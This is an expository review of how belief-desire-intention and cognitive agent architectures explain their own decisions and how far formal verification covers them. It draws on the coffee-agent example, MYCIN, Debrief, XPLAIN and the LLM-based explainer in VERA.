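# Self-explanation in cognitive agent architectures and its compatibility with formal verification

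## Agents that act for stated reasons, and proofs about them

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using three kinds of stored data: beliefs about its surroundings, desires (or goals) it pursues, and intentions, which are what it has committed to doing. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed this vocabulary in the 1980s to describe practical reasoning in people. Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System applied it to software in 1987. Engineers have since written BDI agents for a Mars rover, Earth-orbiting satellites and robotic arms that process nuclear waste (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020, *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*).

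The psychological terms are names for ordinary data. A belief is an entry such as `haveMoney` in a database, a goal is another entry, and an intention is a partly executed list of instructions. Because the entries are separate and readable, designers hoped that a program could cite the belief and goal that led to an action when someone asked why it acted. They also hoped that, if its decisions followed from such entries by fixed rules, someone could prove properties of every decision it could make. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, want both an agent that can report its reasons after an accident or a near miss and a proof that it never deliberately picks an option it believes to be unsafe.

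### How the agent decides

*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Jo, an academic visiting another university who needs coffee. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) restates the example for a software agent. The agent has three ways to get coffee. The kitchen has a free machine that makes poor coffee and needs a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has a free pod machine that makes decent coffee, but Ann has to be in. The shop has the best coffee, but the agent has to pay for it.

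A BDI agent works in a loop that begins with perception. A belief revision function reconciles sensor reports with the agent's existing beliefs. If the coffee agent sees Ann leave the building, it must drop its belief that she is in her office.

Next the agent decides what to pursue. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes this as generating desires and then filtering them into intentions. Desires may conflict, but intentions must be consistent with one another and look achievable given the agent's beliefs. For example, an agent may want both to get coffee from the shop and to be in a seminar across campus in two minutes, but it can intend only one of them.

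Then it looks for a plan, a stored recipe for reaching the goal, and adds it to its intentions. Finally, it executes one step of one intention and restarts the loop, so new perceptions can change what it does next. A step may itself be a new goal, such as getting a staff card, which sends the agent looking for another plan. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) distinguishes BDI agents from purely reactive systems, which map an outside stimulus straight to an action. A BDI agent evaluates the stimulus in light of its current state and can also generate its own events.

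Much of the work on explanation uses a language called AgentSpeak(L), or its best-known implementation, Jason. A plan in AgentSpeak has three parts: a triggering event, a context condition and a body. The shop option might read:

```
+!getCoffee : haveMoney <- goto(shop); pay(shop); getCoffee(shop).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, and `+!` marks a new goal. The context condition, between the colon and the arrow, is what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable. The body follows the arrow and can contain actions, further goals, and steps that change or test the agent's beliefs.

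When a goal arrives, the interpreter collects the plans whose trigger matches it and discards those whose context condition fails. Often more than one plan remains. When the coffee agent has money and Ann is at her desk, it can use either of its two plans, and nothing in their text ranks them. A selection function makes the choice. AgentSpeak has three such functions, which pick the event to handle, the plan to use and the intention to advance, and *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) leaves all three for the programmer to define. So a BDI program need not state why the agent chose one usable plan over another, although it always states when each plan is usable.

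### The coffee agent as a tree

Researchers often set the details of a particular BDI language aside and draw a goal-plan tree, a diagram with the agent's goals at the branching points and its actions at the leaves. For the coffee agent it looks like this:

- Get coffee, by one of:
  - kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available, in this order:
    - get a staff card, by one of:
      - fetch its own card, if it has one
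      - borrow a colleague's, if a colleague is available
    - go to the kitchen
    - get coffee from the machine
  - office coffee, if Ann is in, in this order:
    - go to the office
    - take a pod
    - get coffee from the machine
  - shop coffee, if it has money, in this order:
    - go to the shop
    - pay
    - get the coffee

There are two basic kinds of branching. At an OR node ("by one of"), the agent picks a child whose condition it currently believes to hold. At an AND node, it carries out all the children, here always in a fixed order. Actions also have conditions. The kitchen machine works only if the agent has a card and is in the kitchen, and the earlier steps of that branch are there to meet those conditions.

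The tree also determines what the agent does when a step fails. Suppose the agent sets off for Ann's office and finds that she has left for a meeting. It cannot take a pod, so the whole office sequence fails, and the failure passes up to the nearest OR node, where the agent tries another option. In Winikoff and colleagues' example, Jo ends up at the shop.

The tree sets out the options without ranking them. To rank them, Winikoff and colleagues label each option with the coffee's quality, its cost and the distance, and state how much each attribute matters. Jo cares most about quality, then money, then distance. An ordinary BDI program would run without these labels, so someone has to add them.

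Soar and ACT-R, two prominent cognitive architectures, divide behaviour more finely. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole agent's memory, reasoning and action, into which someone loads the knowledge for a task. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes what the two share. Working memory holds goals and the agent's picture of the current situation, and procedural memory holds if-then rules. Each cycle selects one small act and takes about 50 milliseconds when the architecture models a person. ACT-R fires a single rule per cycle. In Soar, many rules fire in parallel to propose and evaluate candidate acts, called operators, and the agent applies one of them. If it cannot choose, it records the impasse in working memory and starts to reason about it. A BDI programmer writes a whole recipe under the goal it serves, while a long course of action in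 Soar or ACT-R builds up from many cycles. Both architectures also keep statistics, such as a rule's utility (a number learned from reward), and use them to bias the choice. Laird describes a "wall" between these numbers and the agent's own rules, which cannot read them. An ACT-R agent that reported only the contents of its working memory would therefore omit something that influenced its decision. Both architectures also compose new rules as they run, whereas BDI languages typically work from plans that a programmer supplied in advance.

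### Checking every run

Formal verification aims to show mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement for all inputs, whereas testing tries only some of them. One method is to describe the system in logic and deduce the requirement from that description. In another, called model checking, a program automatically searches every state that the system or a model of it can reach, looking for one that breaks the requirement. Some model checkers need a separate model of the agent, while others check the agent program itself.

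A state is a complete snapshot of the agent, including its beliefs, goals and half-finished plans, and the state space is the set of all states the agent can reach. Suppose the coffee agent's starting state depends on just four yes-or-no facts: whether it has its own card, whether a colleague is available, whether Ann is in and whether it has money. There are then 2⁴ = 16 possible starting states. Each further independent fact doubles the number, so thirty facts give more than a billion. Much of the work in model checking goes into limiting this growth.

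Requirements on an agent usually concern whole runs, so the logic needs words for time. "Always", written □, means that something holds at every moment from now on. "Eventually", written ◇, means that it holds at some moment. A toy requirement for the coffee agent might be that it never takes one of Ann's pods unless it believes she is in:

□ (takes a pod → **B** Ann is in)

Here the arrow means "only if", and **B** means "the agent believes that".

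Whether the property holds depends on where the programmer puts the condition "Ann is in". Suppose the programmer attached it only to the office option. The agent would test the condition when it chose that option but not again, so it could walk over, see that Ann had gone, and take a pod anyway. The model checker would find this run and return it as a counterexample. In Winikoff and colleagues' tree, the action of taking a pod also has the condition as a precondition. The agent therefore cannot take this step without believing that Ann is in, and the property holds in every run.

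"Eventually" properties are harder to prove. "Eventually the agent believes it has coffee" (◇ **B** has coffee) is false of this agent, because in one of the sixteen starting points it has no card, no colleague, no Ann and no money, and it cannot get coffee if nothing changes. The property becomes true if we assume that the agent always has money and that nothing goes wrong at the shop, but anyone who relies on the theorem then relies on those assumptions too.

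These formulas describe what the agent believes (**B**), so they can hold even when its beliefs are false. If a faulty sensor reports that Ann is in when she is not, the agent takes the pod and the pod property still holds. Dennis and colleagues accept this deliberately. Instead of checking that nothing bad ever happens (□ ¬bad), they check that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening (□ **B** ¬bad). They have the model checker try every combination of perceptions the agent could receive, and leave the physical effects of its actions to a separate analysis of the control system. The resulting guarantee covers only the agent's decisions, and only for the program that the checker examined. Stringer and colleagues, who want agents to repair their own plans when an action stops working, assume that a changed plan generally means verifying the agent again.

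### Log, explanation, justification, proof

An inquiry into something an agent did might ask for any of four things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A log, or execution trace, is a time-ordered record of one run. In *AgentSpeaX* (2026), Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues assume a log that records the agent's beliefs, the plans available to it and the step it executed at each time stamp. For a trip to the kitchen, the steps would be to fetch its own card, go to the kitchen and get coffee. The log would also record much that had no bearing on those steps.

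An explanation answers somebody's question, and so it has to select. Take that same kitchen run, and suppose that a colleague's card was also available, that the agent had money and that Ann was out. To the question "why did you fetch your own card?", Winikoff's method returns six items:

- the agent wanted kitchen coffee;
- it believed it had a card of its own;
- it believed a staff card was available;
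- it believed Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The last item seems at odds with Jo's taste for good coffee, but it is there because the method, in its basic form, infers preferences from the choice itself: the agent could have gone to the shop and did not, so it must have preferred the kitchen. Other readers might want a different selection from the same log. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, generate explanations at several levels of abstraction, since a developer hunting a bug and a member of the public need different answers.

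A justification is an argument that the action was right by some standard. Suppose the agent borrowed a colleague's card because it wanted coffee and believed the colleague was available. That explanation may be accurate even if the university forbids staff to lend their cards. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a formal vocabulary for describing such agents, distinguishes explanation from justification. It links an intention to the desire it fulfils, the plan it specifies, and a separate item called a justification. Usage elsewhere is looser. *AgentSpeaX* defines its explanation function as one that returns the factors that "justify" a decision, though the function computes which goals, beliefs and preferences contributed to it.

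A proof covers every run. A safety officer can learn something from the pod property about all the agent's future visits to Ann's office, but not why the agent went to the shop last Tuesday or whether the requirement was sensible.

### Three views and five questions

Researchers disagree about how much remains of the original hope that agents could both explain their actions and be formally verified. Some hold that an agent with explicit goals already has the reasons for its actions and can explain itself by reporting them. Others hold that a good explanation needs knowledge the program lacks, such as the reasons for preferring one usable plan to another. A third view is that assurance should come from verifying the agent's decisions, and that explanation is at best a supplement.

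Five questions divide these views:

1. Does the explanation match what the agent actually did?
2. Does it help the people who receive it?
3. If engineers add an explainer (the component that turns an execution trace into an answer) to an agent they have already verified, does the verified behaviour stay the same?
4. Can anyone prove the explanations themselves correct?
5. How far do explanation and proof reach when parts of the agent come from machine learning and contain no plans to read?

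## The view that an agent with explicit goals can explain itself

The coffee agent's program already contains most of what a sensible explanation of its trip to the shop would mention. The agent could not have adopted the shop plan without the goal of getting coffee and the belief that it had money. People who think such an agent can explain itself start from the fact that its explanation would cite the same items the program read when it made its choice, and that these items have names a person can understand. Nobody has to build a second model to guess how the agent decided, as engineers often do with a neural network. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, a review of the field, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) conclude that generating explanations for a BDI agent is "straightforward" because the agent reasons in symbols.

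### From expert systems to simulated pilots

The expectation is older than BDI programming. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred if-then rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections. One rule was, roughly, that if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, it may well be a *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from its task. To choose a drug it needed to identify the organism, so it looked for rules that concluded something about identity. To apply a rule it had to check the conditions, and it asked the doctor about any that it could not work out from other rules.

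The doctor could interrupt with two commands, WHY and HOW. If the doctor typed WHY when MYCIN asked whether the organism grew without oxygen, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established and the conclusion the rule would support. Typing WHY again showed why MYCIN needed that conclusion. HOW listed the rules that had produced a given conclusion. MYCIN assembled these replies from the rules and goals it was using at the time, rather than retrieving text written in advance.

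MYCIN's WHY and HOW questions also work on the coffee agent's goal-plan tree. The goal above a step answers WHY, and the steps below a goal answer HOW. But a MYCIN consultation paused while the doctor asked about it. An agent acts in a changing world, and may have dropped the beliefs behind an action by the time somebody asks about it.

W. Lewis Johnson dealt with this problem in Debrief, an explainer for a simulated fighter pilot called TacAir-Soar. The pilot ran on the Soar architecture and flew missions in a battlefield simulator. Debrief let users question it after a mission, as human pilots customarily are. In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) rejected the obvious method of printing the rules that fired. He argued that such traces contain too much about the implementation and too little about the domain or the reasons for the program's design. They are also long,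 since more than 6,000 rules fire in a typical TacAir-Soar run.

Debrief stores the situation instead, and reruns the decision later. During the mission it records each decision of a kind that a programmer has marked as explainable, along with whatever has changed in working memory since the previous record. Suppose a user later asks why the pilot started using its weapons against an approaching aircraft. Debrief then proceeds as follows:

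1. It rebuilds the contents of working memory at the time of the decision.
2. It runs the pilot's decision procedure on this rebuilt situation, cut off from the simulator, and checks that the procedure again selects weapons.
3. It removes one fact and runs the procedure again. If the procedure now selects something else, the fact mattered.
4. It repeats the test for the other facts. When a fact that matters describes something complex, such as the other aircraft, it tests each attribute of that thing separately.

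Explaining the weapons decision took seven runs on altered situations, two to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to find which of its attributes did. The resulting reasons are ones a human pilot might give: the aircraft was known to be hostile, the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and the pilot had already chosen a path for the interception. The user could then ask why the rules allowed an attack, and Debrief answered that the pilot had identified the aircraft electronically and that a surveillance plane had confirmed the identification. It also reported that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown towards the aircraft to close the distance.

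This is good evidence for the view because so little of the explanation came from a person. The programmer specifies what working memory contains and which decisions to explain, and Debrief determines by experiment how the pilot gets from those contents to the decisions. Johnson also gives an exact test for what counts as a reason. A factor is critical if the decision would have been different without it. But if either of two facts would have been enough to produce the decision, a procedure that removes facts one at a time will miss both, because removing either one leaves the other to produce the same decision.

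A Soar agent runs on explicit rules but has no direct access to them, so Debrief had to experiment. Johnson describes this lack of access as a deliberate feature of Soar that reflects how hard people find it to inspect their own memory processes.

### Beliefs and goals as the answer

BDI plans are easier to inspect, since another program can read their text. Around 2010 Maaike Harbers and her colleagues used this to build explainers for virtual training, in which a trainee practises alongside simulated people. According to Sado and colleagues, a log stores the agent's past mental states and actions, and on request an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals for the explanation. If a simulated boy opens a window, the explanation might be that he believed someone was outside, or that he wanted to see who it was. People often misjudge what others know and want in a crisis, and the designers hoped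 trainees would notice such mistakes if they could see what a simulated colleague actually believed.

In 2010, Joost Broekens, Harbers, Koen Hindriks and others applied the approach to an agent that makes pancakes. Its goal-plan tree has 22 nodes, 14 of which are actions. Hindriks also helped to develop GOAL, a language for programming agents that derive their actions from beliefs and goals. People explain their own actions by their beliefs and goals, so *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page from the GOAL project, asks whether programming agents this way also produces software that explains itself. The page is optimistic but cautions that the explanations given by the expert system MYCIN seem to have been useful mainly to developers who were debugging it.

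Winikoff points out that Harbers's explainers used fixed patterns rather than a general algorithm that would work on any tree. One pattern gives the goal and the belief that made the chosen plan usable. Winikoff and colleagues illustrate it for a trip to Ann's office: "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room". Both parts may be true, but if the agent also had money, the explanation leaves out why it did not go to the shop.

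In 2017, Pat Langley and colleagues named the wider ambition "explainable agency". Sado and colleagues describe what it requires of a robot that has explored some terrain by itself and now faces its supervisor's questions. The robot has to explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered. It also has to report which actions it carried out and why, where events departed from the plan, and how it adapted, all in terms that the supervisor understands. To do this, it needs a record of the options it rejected and what it expected to happen, as well as a list of its actions.

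In 2020, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher made it a requirement that a rational agent have explicit reasons for its choices and be able to explain them. An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Without Debrief, TacAir-Soar would still have used stored facts to decide to fire, but it could not have reported which facts mattered. Conversely, engineers could attach a text generator to a neural controller and get a plausible sentence about every move, but the sentences would not report explicit reasons, because the controller would have none.

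Explicit reasons also matter for verification. If an agent had no identifiable belief about Ann, a model checker could not test the requirement about her pods, and an explainer would have no belief to cite.

### How people explain what they do

A causal account of an agent's action could cite many parts of the running program besides its beliefs and goals, such as memory addresses, queue lengths and the order of its plans. The usual argument for citing beliefs and goals comes from Bertram Malle, a psychologist who studies how people explain behaviour.

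*Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents* summarises his account. People regard an action as intentional if the actor wanted the outcome, believed the action would produce it, intended to act, had the necessary skill and was aware of all this. When they explain intentional actions, they cite the actor's reasons about 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise they may cite the background to those reasons, as in "she invited him home because she is a friendly person", or what made the action possible, as in "she finished the exam within the hour because she had studied hard for weeks".

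In Malle's scheme, reasons are beliefs, desires and valuings. A valuing expresses a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. If Jo walks to the shop, a colleague might say that he wanted coffee (a desire), thought Ann was out (a belief), or can't stand the kitchen coffee (a valuing). Malle counts a mental state as a reason for an action only if it played a part in the reasoning that led the person to intend that action.

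Winikoff and colleagues build their case on this account. People explain one another's behavior in terms of beliefs and goals, and experiments by de Graaf and Malle and by Thellman and colleagues indicate that they do the same for robots. A BDI agent stores beliefs and goals, so someone who knows nothing about BDI programming should be able to understand an explanation in those terms.

The argument supports the form of the answer but doesn't show that the answer is true. A listener would understand "I believed Ann was out" just as easily if the explanation were false. Malle's condition is hard to check in another person, but an engineer can inspect a BDI agent's interpreter to see whether it tested a belief before adopting a plan.

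However, Malle's concepts only partly match the program. Standard BDI agents have beliefs and goals but no valuings, so Winikoff and colleagues had to add them. Their explainer also uses the term more narrowly. A valuing is a statement that the agent preferred one available option to another, without implying that it liked or disliked anything.

People also select among their reasons, often mentioning only a belief or only a desire. Their choice depends partly on what the listener already knows and partly on how they want the actor to look. People explaining their own actions tend to favour beliefs, which make the action seem rational, while observers cite desires more often than beliefs. An explainer that returns every relevant belief and goal uses Malle's terms but does not select among reasons as he observed people doing.

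### Computing an explanation

Winikoff and colleagues turned this vocabulary into an algorithm in 2021, and Winikoff restates it compactly. The explainer receives a goal-plan tree, the sequence of actions the agent performed, a record of which conditions held, and a question of the form "why did you do X?". If the agent never did X, the answer is "I didn't". Otherwise the explainer returns a set of explanatory factors, each a desire, a belief or a valuing. Each factor has a time tag, for runs in which beliefs change.

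In words, the explanation of X is the union of five sets:

```
wanted N           N is a goal above X in the tree, but not an OR node
believed c         c is a precondition of X or of an earlier action,
                   unless an action that had to come first made c true
believed c         c is the condition on X or on a node above X
believed not c     c is the condition of an option that was unavailable
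                   at an OR node above X
preferred M to N   at an OR node above X, the agent took option M
                   although option N was available
```

The desire rule moves up the tree, as MYCIN's WHY command did. It skips OR nodes because their children are more informative. For example, a listener learns more from "I wanted office coffee" than from "I wanted coffee".

Three rules produce beliefs. The precondition rule collects what had to be true for the agent to reach X and do it, except for anything the agent itself brought about along the way. For example, the agent has to be at the shop to get coffee there, but the explanation does not mention its location because it went to the shop in the previous steps. The rule for conditions on X and its ancestors collects the tests that the agent passed on its way down the tree. The rule for excluded alternatives covers other branches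 that the agent could not have taken because their conditions failed.

The valuing rule deals with the remaining options. Winikoff distinguishes factors that explain why the agent was able to do X (preconditions and ancestor conditions) from those that explain why it chose to (excluded alternatives and valuings).

Now take the question "why did you fetch your own card?", asked about the kitchen run described earlier, in which a colleague's card was available, the agent had money and Ann was out. Reading upwards from the action, the tree has "get a staff card" (an OR node), then "kitchen coffee" (a sequence), then "get coffee" (an OR node). The rules give:

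| Rule | What it finds | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "Kitchen coffee" is the only goal above the action that is not an OR node | It wanted kitchen coffee |
| Preconditions | Fetching its own card requires that it has one; there were no earlier actions | It believed it had its own card |
| Conditions on the action and its ancestors | The own-card option again requires a card of its own; kitchen coffee requires an available staff card | It believed a staff card was available |
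| Excluded alternatives | Office coffee was unavailable because Ann was out | It believed Ann was not in her office |
| Valuing, at "get a staff card" | It could have borrowed a colleague's card | It preferred its own card to a colleague's |
| Valuing, at "get coffee" | It could have gone to the shop | It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee |

The agent's belief that it had its own card appears twice, as a precondition of the action and as the condition on that option. Because a set contains each member only once, the seven findings become six factors.

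Small changes to the situation alter the answer in predictable ways. If no colleague had been around, the answer would include the belief that no colleague was available instead of the agent's preference for its own card. Each option that the agent passes over at an ordinary OR node adds one factor, either a failed condition or a preference. A choice among five options therefore adds four factors, and the answer gets longer with every such choice above the action.

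The answer also depends on which step the question is about. For "why did you get coffee from the machine?", the same rules return five factors: the goal of kitchen coffee, the agent's three beliefs about its own card, an available staff card and Ann's absence, and the preference for the kitchen over the shop. The rules exclude having a card in hand and being in the kitchen because, although these are preconditions of this step, the agent's earlier actions achieved them. They also exclude the preference between cards because the choice of card is not above this step in the tree.

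Winikoff adjusts the rules for OR nodes that do not involve a free choice. If the programmer fixed the order in which the agent considers its options, the explainer reports only the failed conditions of the options before the chosen one, and no preference. If the options are mutually exclusive, it reports neither failed conditions nor a preference, since the chosen option's condition already implies that the other conditions failed.

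The 2021 version gives fuller explanations. They include preparatory factors, for example that the agent went to the kitchen because it had to be there to get coffee. They also include failures, so when Jo finds Ann gone and ends up at the shop, the explanation includes his failed attempt to get coffee from her office. If someone has labelled the options with quality, cost and distance, the explainer can also give reasons for a preference. For example, it can report that the agent chose the kitchen over the shop because the kitchen was cheaper and closer, even though quality matters most to the agent. Winikoff and colleagues implemented this with an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, uses AgentSpeak plans and an execution trace to answer questions about why an agent did one thing rather than another.

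### How far the mechanism carries the view

The programmer put the condition "Ann is in" on the office option to make the agent behave sensibly, not to supply an explanation, and the explainer found it there. If the programmer adds a fourth source of coffee with its own condition, later explanations will mention it where it is relevant, without further work. The view is right to the extent that a program with explicit goals and conditions stores material for an answer, which a short, general procedure can retrieve.

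The answer is faithful if it cites only what contributed to the decision. Whether it does depends on how well the tree matches the program that ran. The rule for excluded alternatives reports Ann's absence whenever she was out and the node allows a free choice. But an interpreter may try plans in a fixed order and stop at the first usable one. If kitchen coffee came first, the interpreter might never have checked whether Ann was in. A correct tree would mark that node as ordered, and the explanation would not mention Ann. The explainer cannot detect a node that was marked incorrectly.

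The answer may also contain too little information to satisfy the person who asked. Because the basic version infers preferences from choices, it would report that the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop even if the selection function had picked a plan at random. Someone who already knew that the agent had money and went to the kitchen would learn nothing from that report. The labels for quality, cost and distance would help explain the choice, but only if the agent used them to make it.

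Six factors are a lot for a question about a staff card, which most people would answer with just "I had mine on me". Winikoff can cut the answer to two factors if the questioner asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's. Whether people understand the agent better with six factors, two or none depends on the people, and the goal-plan tree contains no information about them.

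## The view that explanation needs knowledge the program does not hold

Suppose the coffee agent's programmer lists the kitchen plan above the shop plan, and the interpreter takes the first plan whose context condition holds:

```
+!getCoffee : staffCardAvailable <- !getKitchenCoffee.
+!getCoffee : haveMoney <- goto(shop); pay(shop); getCoffee(shop).
```

An agent with both a card and money will go to the kitchen. The programmer may have put that plan first because the coffee is free, because the kitchen is closer, or for no particular reason. The program file and the log of every run would be the same in each case.

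Winikoff's explainer cannot fill this gap. When options are ordered, it reports only why earlier ones failed, and here there was no earlier option. It would explain how the agent was able to use the kitchen, but not why it did not choose the shop.

Two researchers working on medical expert systems described the same gap in 1983, four years before the Procedural Reasoning System. They argued that a program can act correctly even when only the people who wrote its rules know the reasons for them. If so, an explainer needs knowledge from outside the program.

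### The reasons behind a drug dose

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) started from the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the toxic dose is not much larger than the useful one. The program therefore reduced the dose for patients with conditions that make them more sensitive to the drug, such as high blood calcium.

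In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure. Others were confused by its wording and wondered, for instance, whether "stable" kidney function could still be abnormal. Others wanted a justification, including one who asked why the program was making a temporary reduction. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

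The old advisor explained itself by translating its code into English, which can answer questions about calculation. For high calcium, it reported that it set the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia to a list. It could not give the medical reason, because nobody had put that into the program. Calcium and digitalis both increase the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, and together they can set off a dangerous rhythm. The program reduced the dose just as well without this information. Swartout compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

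His remedy was to have another program write the advisor and keep a record of its work. XPLAIN's program writer draws on a model of medical causes and effects and on a set of general methods, which Swartout calls domain principles. It produces the calcium check as follows:

1. It starts from an abstract goal, "administer digitalis", and breaks it into smaller goals. One of these is to anticipate toxicity.
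2. It looks for a principle that serves this goal. The one it finds applies to any drug: if some finding in the patient adds to a dangerous effect of the drug, reduce the dose when that finding is present, and otherwise maintain it.
3. It searches the medical model for findings that fit, and gets two: high calcium and low potassium.
4. It writes a check for each finding and saves the facts that matched the principle.
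5. It continues in this way until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication.

Later, the advisor may ask a doctor for the patient's potassium level. If the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN consults the saved record. It answers that low potassium and digitalis both have this effect on the heart's pacemaking, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the system reduces the dose when potassium is low.

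Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake, which a translation of the old advisor's code into English would have repeated. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as another source of sensitivity to digitalis. XPLAIN's principle requires that a finding's effects at least add to those of the drug, and myxedema's do not. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, which calls for a different correction.

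XPLAIN rebuilt major parts of the advisor but not all of it. Swartout's only evidence that its explanations are better is a comparison of examples with the old explanations, and he did not test the new ones on doctors.

### Rules that their authors could not explain

William Clancey encountered the problem when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule contained the age and the prohibition, but none of the steps between them. A doctor who knows those steps can tell when to break the rule, for example when the infection might kill the child.

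Clancey divides the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy. Support is what justifies a rule, such as the effect on teeth. Structure is the classification that organises the rules, such as the division of meningitis into common and unusual causes. Strategy is the plan for working through them, such as considering common causes first. MYCIN's rules contained some of this knowledge implicitly. One rule tested whether the patient was over 17 before it tested for alcoholism, which avoided a pointless question about a child. But MYCIN had no entry connecting age with alcoholism, so it could not explain the order.

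Other orderings had no reason behind them. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when someone had entered each rule. If a student asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer was that rule 535 comes before rule 543. Similarly, if a kitchen plan comes first only because the programmer typed it first, an explainer that offered a sensible motive, such as price, would be making it up.

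Clancey and his colleagues also found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they had consciously taken. The team later reorganised MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN, a system that kept strategy separate from medical facts. They needed many hours with the original rule authors to work out what the rules were for.

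Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) preferred to call a justification a design rationale, and no longer regarded it as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He thought it should cite the previous version's shortcomings in use. By that standard, a useful note in the coffee agent's file might be "moved the kitchen above the shop after complaints about cost".

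### Whose reason is it?

People who think an agent with explicit goals can explain itself can reasonably reply that most of what Swartout and Clancey found missing is justification rather than explanation. The coffee agent took the first usable plan without weighing prices. If it reported "I went to the kitchen because the coffee is free", the explanation would be unfaithful because it would present the programmer's reason as the agent's own.

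The reply is correct about that sentence, but the sentence is easy to repair: "The kitchen plan comes first in my program, and the programmer put it first because the coffee is free." This version is faithful about the decision and also explains the program's order. The first half alone would satisfy few people who wonder why the agent ignored the shop, and the second half has to come from somebody who knows the programmer's reason.

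### A model kept for explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of how people explain things to one another, argues that an agent needs a model of its own decision making that exists only for explanation. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of insects, spiders and similar animals. If someone asks why the program put a picture in one group instead of another, the cause is hard to find in the sorting algorithm. Miller would keep a simpler symbolic model beside the algorithm to record when the program detected certain properties and when it assigned a category. The explainer would reason over these records.

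He accepts that this model may be only an approximation. He also recommends such a model for systems that people can already read, such as decision trees, because a form that suits computation may not suit explanation.

Part of his case is that "why" questions come at different levels. Someone who asks why a search-and-rescue robot took a certain action may want to know its goal, the model of the world that its planner used, or how the planning algorithm compared the options. An answer about the goal does not help someone asking about the algorithm. People also ask how a system knows a fact, such as that spiders have eight legs. To answer that, a model of the system would have to cover how it learned as well as how it decides.

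Miller bases this argument on studies of human explanation and cites no experiment that compares agents with and without such a self-model. The argument is most persuasive for systems like the picture sorter, whose internal numbers have no everyday names. A BDI agent already has named goals and beliefs, but the explainers for BDI agents are closer to Miller's proposal than they may appear. If someone draws a goal-plan tree separately from the agent's code and labels its options with quality, cost and distance, they have made a simplified model of the agent's decisions for the purpose of explanation.

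### A self-model in VERA

A group at Georgia Tech has built self-models for several educational programs. *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents* (Sushri, Dass and colleagues, 2024) describes the one for VERA, an online tool that students use to model and simulate ecosystems.

The self-model uses a format called Task-Method-Knowledge. A task is a goal with its inputs and outputs. For example, "finish an ecology experiment" needs a project and produces a model of an ecosystem. A method describes how VERA accomplishes a task, as states and the transitions between them. The knowledge part defines the concepts that the tasks and methods mention. Since tasks divide into smaller tasks, the self-model resembles a goal-plan tree with a glossary. VERA's core developers wrote the self-model by hand from the software documentation, then converted it, also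 by hand, into a format that other programs can read.

When a student asks a question, the system goes through three stages:

1. **Classify the question.** A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, decides whether the question is about a method, about something else in the self-model, or unanswerable. For a question about a method, the system loads the tasks and methods. For other answerable questions it loads the knowledge part as well.
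2. **Find the relevant entries.** A search program converts text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and returns the four entries whose numbers are most similar to the question's.
3. **Write the answer.** The language model receives the question and the four entries, drafts an answer and refines it. If the question is about a method, the prompt also directs the model to work through the smaller steps. Its instructions are to admit ignorance if the answer is not in the files.

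Sushri and colleagues work through the question of how best to use VERA's output. The search returned the entries for the ecology model, "what if" experiments, the user and the explanation module itself. Their similarity scores all fell between 63 and 66 per cent, so the search hardly distinguished between them. The language model then generated advice for the student to vary the parameters, run simulations and draw conclusions from the results. The advice is reasonable, but its four sentences exceeded the limit of one or two in the model's instructions. The instruction against making things up is therefore not a guarantee either.

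Sushri and colleagues evaluated the explainer with 66 questions adapted from published lists of things people ask about AI systems. The explainer's own developer rated each answer high, medium or low for completeness, relevance to the question, and accuracy. Every rating was high except one medium, given to an answer that did not keep closely enough to the question. Another researcher reviewed some of the ratings, and no students took part. The researchers call the evaluation preliminary and acknowledge that familiarity with the system may have influenced how they framed the questions and interpreted the answers.

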